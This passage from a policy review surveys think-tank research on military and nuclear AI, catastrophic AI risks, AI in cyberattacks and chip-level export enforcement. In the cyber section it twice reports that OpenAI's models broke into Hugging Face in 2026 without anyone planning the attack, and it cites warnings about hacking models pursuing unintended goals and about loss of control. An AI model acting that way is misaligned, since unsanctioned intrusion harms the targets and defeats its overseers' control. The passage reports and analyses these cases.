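Horowitz left the Pentagon in 2024 and returned to Penn. In February 2026, only 35 countries endorsed the final document of a summit in Spain, compared with about 60 at each of the previous two, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Horowitz and Kahn responded in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, arguing that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should keep the summits going and take over the declaration's work of helping militaries use AI safely. That would be useful to the countries taking part, but it would do little about American and Chinese boats in the same disputed waters.

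### A human in the loop

The first draft of the declaration also had a clause on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. It was dropped during the negotiations because many states without nuclear weapons thought that agreeing to limits on the weapons would make them seem legitimate. Depp wanted the United States to pursue the clause with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have nuclear weapons.

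Two months earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) had explained why it mattered. They accept that AI could make nuclear war less likely by giving more reliable warning of an attack and by strengthening a country's second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate. But a false alarm could be catastrophic. In 1983 a Soviet system reported that several American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the number was suspiciously low, and ground radar had not picked up any missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction, whereas software might have treated the warning as real.

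The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. If its sensors detected a nuclear strike and no word came from headquarters, Perimeter would reportedly pass the authority to launch to a fairly junior officer. It was meant to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, because they would know that retaliation was certain. But a fault in the sensors or communications could leave that officer to decide whether to launch when nobody had attacked.

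Since 2022, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Depp and Scharre think this policy is right but too vague. An officer could pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without judging the evidence, and there would still be a human in the loop. Human operators were also in the loop when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. People tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias, and even someone who doesn't may miss a rare error after watching a screen for hours.

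How a system presents its findings also matters. If it detects that a missile is taking on fuel, it could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch". The first describes what it has detected and may lead an analyst to look for more evidence, while the second is a conclusion that may be wrong. Depp and Scharre also ask whether the military should require two independent algorithms to agree, just as it now confirms an attack with two kinds of sensor. This might help less than it seems to, because with almost no real data on nuclear attacks, both algorithms would have to learn from simulations and could pick up the same mistakes.

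Depp and Scharre are firmer about nuclear-armed drones. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send out an uncrewed bomber only as a warning and then lose contact with it. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact. They want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft meant to return, and to explicitly reject systems like Perimeter.

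In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call this agreement a valuable first step. They add that nuclear uses of AI are not currently a priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Horowitz thinks some fears about nuclear AI assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders want to decide themselves whether to use nuclear weapons, and militaries want systems that work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that the danger depends mostly on how confident a country is in its second-strike forces. If it is sure they would survive an attack, it has little reason to automate. If it fears losing them, or its leaders, it may risk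 automating, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. AI could create this fear by making submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to track.

He has also found a second reason why a government might automate. For *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public. All respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some, chosen at random, also read that the attack would be launched automatically. Reading this made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat, and the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down.

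It isn't clear why more politicians gave way to the automatic threat, since on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their own estimates and could not imagine bargaining with a computer. The survey also told them that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemies that it wasn't bluffing. The result still led Horowitz to support a legally binding ban on automated nuclear launch, although he and Schwartz admit that it might be impossible to verify compliance.

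## What have Drexel, Withers and Fist published on catastrophic risk and AI chips?

Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, who worked together in CNAS's technology program, wrote about catastrophic risks from AI beyond nuclear weapons, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and financial crashes. Tim Fist studied whether governments could control the chips that the most powerful AI systems need.

### What counts as a catastrophe

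Drexel and Withers wrote CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) because they thought national security officials were overlooking AI risks that fell between existing harms, such as discrimination, and the possible extinction of humanity. These risks got less attention than either extreme, even though the government already treated nuclear escalation, biological attacks and financial meltdowns as priorities.

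They define a catastrophe by how well governments can cope with it. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe demands everything a state can do, and at first the state can't manage the effects or manages them badly, so many people die or the economy is severely damaged. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. By this definition, the same event could be a catastrophe in one country and only a disaster in a better prepared one, which is partly why they put so much weight on American resilience.

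They sort the causes into four groups: dangerous new capabilities, technical failures, the way organisations fit AI into complicated systems, and the conditions in which companies develop it. The causes are most dangerous in combination. For example, a bank might rush out a trading system to keep up with a competitor. If the system misreads an unusual market, the traders have learned to trust it and don't step in, and other banks' systems react to its trades within seconds, the result could be a crash that no single failure would have caused.

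Drexel and Withers did not think AI had yet significantly changed the risk of catastrophe in any one field. They recommended better testing of general-purpose models and a review across government departments of AI's effects on high-risk fields. They also wanted the US government to plan for AI catastrophes that begin abroad, above all in China. The Chinese government was pushing AI development hard, had a record of mishandling crises, and censored news of accidents, which makes it harder to learn from them.

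This argument is reasonable about how a country responds to accidents, but weaker as a forecast of where they will start. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began at OpenAI, an American company. It was far from a catastrophe, and censorship could be hiding similar accidents in China. Still, commercial competition can also lead companies to take risks, and the two authors list it among their causes.

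### Biological weapons

Two months later Drexel and Withers published *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (CNAS, 2024). The heads of leading AI companies had warned that their systems might help terrorists, and Vice President Kamala Harris had said that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Drexel and Withers took the possibility seriously but thought AI was adding only slightly to the danger at the time.

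They named four developments that could change this. Two would let more people attempt an attack: AI models that give effective instructions for advanced experiments, and automated laboratories that reduce the need for practical skill. The other two could make an attack worse: progress in engineering viruses precisely, and research into why some people are genetically more vulnerable to a disease. That research could help doctors, but also someone who wanted to target a particular group.

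The main uncertainty was how useful the new capabilities would be in practice. A model may answer a biologist's questions correctly and still be little use to someone who can't carry out the experiment. CNAS says the capabilities "might, in theory," help advanced actors.

Drexel and Withers recommended regular tests of what general-purpose models can do in biology, and more research on AI safety. They thought the government might eventually have to license some specialised biological design tools. They also wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers more carefully. Such screening is useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong, because an attacker may need to buy genetic material whether or not the instructions came from AI.

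### Race China or talk to it?

Drexel's next major report, *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), is much more pessimistic about working with China. He rated the chances of cooperation in four areas where American and Chinese use of AI raises moral questions for everyone else.

| Area | Chance of US-Chinese cooperation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI in war | Low | Both governments think AI could be decisive militarily |
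| AI and state power, including surveillance | Negligible | They want opposite things |
| Genetics and reproduction | Low | Their values differ, and China has a record of reproductive control |
| Catastrophic risks | Medium-low | China's safety culture is weak, whatever its regulations require |

Drexel concludes from this that nearly equal capabilities in the two countries would be dangerous. If one refuses to accept limits, the other must either accept a disadvantage or drop its own limits, and standards fall on both sides. A country with a big lead can keep its limits without falling behind. It can also spread its standards by selling its technology, which Drexel thinks may do more for safety than a narrow agreement with Beijing.

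He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead in computing, data, talent and institutions as far as it can. He also wants it to talk less abroad about the risks of AI, because some developing countries suspect that safety rules are a way to hold them back. He proposes that it set up a fund with its allies for technology that supports democracy, equal to 15 per cent of China's estimated annual spending on technology for authoritarian control. He still supports continued diplomatic work on norms for military AI and nuclear command, and quieter work on AI safety.

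His argument depends on the lead being large and lasting, but he notes that America's decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union was very short-lived. If the same happened with AI, the United States would end up in the near-equality he fears, having put less effort into agreements that might have made it safer.

Trying to extend a lead can also weaken standards, since testing takes time. Scharre has long worried about this in military competition. Drexel answers that the race has already begun and that there is no better feasible option. That may be a good reason to compete, but a government can't use it to decide how much testing to give up.

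*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a later CNAS report, takes a different view. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on China, credits the report to Jacob Stokes. Stokes assumes that AGI is close or already exists and asks how it would affect the rivalry. He doesn't try to predict whether it will arrive.

Stokes doubts that building AGI first would automatically make a country dominant. The country would still have to find valuable tasks that the system could do more cheaply than the alternatives, then turn the results into wealth or military strength. He identifies five ways AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, a large-scale loss of control, and political upheaval. A loss of control could weaken even the country that built AGI first.

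Stokes then goes through four stages: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The two governments may not know which stage they are in, because AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight. A country that wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed might act recklessly. He concludes that rivalry and coordination will be in constant tension, and that governments should manage this tension because neither unrestrained competition nor full cooperation is realistic.

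Stokes wants Washington to keep American technology out of Chinese AI development, rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. He also wants diplomatic channels with Beijing that cover AGI. These aims may conflict, because Chinese officials who learned that the United States was preparing to intervene would have a reason to hide their progress, which would make talks less useful.

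Drexel's low expectations of diplomacy have held up only in part. The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons came before his report. In May 2026, according to CNAS, the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, which is still far from an agreement that changes what either country builds. Shortly before that meeting, Stokes and Daniel Remler had argued for talks on military AI, saying the two sides could agree on ways to prevent accidents without setting unrealistic limits on new weapons.

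Drexel has since moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, and has continued to write about the values at stake. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he argues that a moral contest underlies the military and economic one. He writes that American leaders agree that AI will affect the balance of power with China but have not agreed on how to ensure it advances American values.

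### Will AI help hackers or defenders?

Withers went on to study cyberattacks. Attackers start with an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) explains that AI has so far helped to offset this advantage. AI can monitor a whole network at all hours and respond to an intrusion in seconds. Defenders can also pool what they learn, while attackers usually have to work in secret.

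He thinks this could change, partly because of cost. Ordinary security software is cheap to run, so a company can use it everywhere. The best AI models do better the longer they run, but every extra hour costs money. If a thorough AI search for flaws cost $1,000 per program, a company with 10,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick 50 and spend $50,000. At $1 per program, the company could check everything for $10,000, and the attacker's advantage would mostly disappear.

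Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. But the newest models, which can find flaws that older ones miss, remain expensive. Defenders can share the expense when thousands of companies use the same program, because its maker can check it once for all of them. The cost problem is therefore probably worst for software that only one organisation uses.

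Automation worries him more. A cyberattack happens fast once it starts, but a sophisticated one can take months and thousands of hours of work to prepare. This helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI could do the whole job, from choosing a target to causing damage, a government could time attacks to support an invasion, and officials on the other side might have too little time to de-escalate. An AI system working inside a network might also need less contact with its operators, and that contact is one of the things defenders look for.

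Attackers can also tolerate less reliable AI. If an automated attack fails, the attacker can often try again, but a defensive system that makes a mistake might lock a hospital's staff out of their own computers. Some attackers also don't mind hurting bystanders. The NotPetya malware, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

In September 2025 Withers still called a fully autonomous hacker "speculative", because AI systems tended to lose focus during long tasks. He added that progress was fast. The evaluation organisation METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months.

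Less than a year later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though no one had planned the attack for them. Withers was right to take automation seriously, but it came sooner than the word "speculative" suggested. The accident also supports his warning that a model trained to hack may pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

One successful break-in doesn't settle whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because it doesn't show how many attacks AI has stopped. Better evidence is hard to find because, as a commentary in CNAS's digest notes, the US government has no systematic way to tell whether a cyberattack relied on new AI capabilities. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

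Withers thinks the outcome can still change. He wants software companies to build in security from the start, and Congress to give a government body the authority to test advanced models or order tests. He also suggests releasing the most powerful tools in stages, so that defenders of important software can fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. Staged release works best if a stronger model finds every flaw a weaker one would. If weaker models sometimes find different flaws, as human researchers do, an attacker with a weaker model could still find one that the defenders missed.

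The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that controlled access and chip export controls may buy time by slowing the spread of hacking tools, but that the technology diffuses too quickly for them to hold it back for long. In the longer term, AI could favour defenders, provided governments and companies keep investing in better defences.

### How a chip could refuse to work

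Fist's best-known idea is that AI chips themselves would enforce some export rules, which would make the controls more precise. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the limits, and very broad limits hurt American companies. Onni Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed this alternative in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which CNAS published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

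Each data centre chip would contain a small protected component called a security module. The module would check that the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, is genuine and up to date, and would stop the chip from working if it wasn't. This would also force users to install fixes for newly found security flaws.

The module could also prove to an outsider what software the chip is running, a process called remote attestation. Typically, the chip signs a report on its software with a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the outsider uses a matching public key to check that the report came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. If the technique were developed further, a company could prove how much computation or which dataset it had used to train a model, without handing over the model or the data. Governments could use such proofs to check compliance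 with a future AI treaty.

A use licence would add a way to enforce the rules. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue a digital licence for one particular chip, valid for a limited time, and the module would check it before letting the chip run. The owner would have to renew the licence before it expired. If the regulator learned that someone had smuggled the chip, or if the owner refused a legally required check, it could decline to renew the licence, and the chip would stop without anyone having to find it or send it a signal.

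Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check the chips in its data centres. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a firmware-based licensing system that might work on existing chips within a year. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary features, since it can verify its firmware, block a return to an older version, and keep records in protected memory.

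The main difficulty is stopping a chip's owner from breaking its security features. Companies designed most of these features to keep out remote hackers, but a smuggler has physical access to the chip and can open it, probe its circuits or try to extract its key. Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest starting with firmware licences for exports to places where smuggling is likely. Manufacturers could then make chips that show permanent signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit. The last step would be chips that resist tampering without inspections. They estimate that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the necessary security.

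Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, so an attack that needs expensive equipment and careful work on each one could be impractical. A flaw that lets someone unlock every chip with the same software would be far worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems as severe and unsolved, and points out that manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making a chip. They might have to replace millions of chips.

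Someone could also sabotage the security module before the chip leaves the factory. In a later paper on this problem, *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and that manufacturers need several layers of checks.

### Smuggling and the argument over back doors

How useful this is depends partly on how many chips smugglers are moving. In a 2025 report, Erich Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Better policing might be enough at the low end, but at the high end smugglers would be supplying Chinese developers with enough chips to seriously weaken the controls.

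Some smugglers buy through shell companies, so the name on an order may reveal little about where the chips will go. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri proposed hardware features to address this. For example, a chip could help to prove its location by answering a signed message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, a chip sold to a company there could not pass that test from Shanghai. Checking a location is also less intrusive than licensing, because it doesn't give anyone the power to turn the chip off.

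Chip makers worry that foreign customers won't trust such products. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Nvidia responded the next month that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them, since hackers could use them too. The same paper warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may turn to other suppliers if they associate American chips with surveillance.

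Aarne, Fist and Withers anticipated part of this objection. Their design involves no secret monitoring, and the owner would know what the chip reports. But a licence that a foreign government can refuse to renew is a kill switch in practice, even if everyone knows about it. They hope to win over manufacturers by offering easier access to export markets in return for better security. That might satisfy Nvidia, but it doesn't protect a buyer in another country if the US government later changes its policy.

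American lawmakers have so far focused on the location of chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify where they are. CNAS researchers were still calling for such a requirement in 2026.
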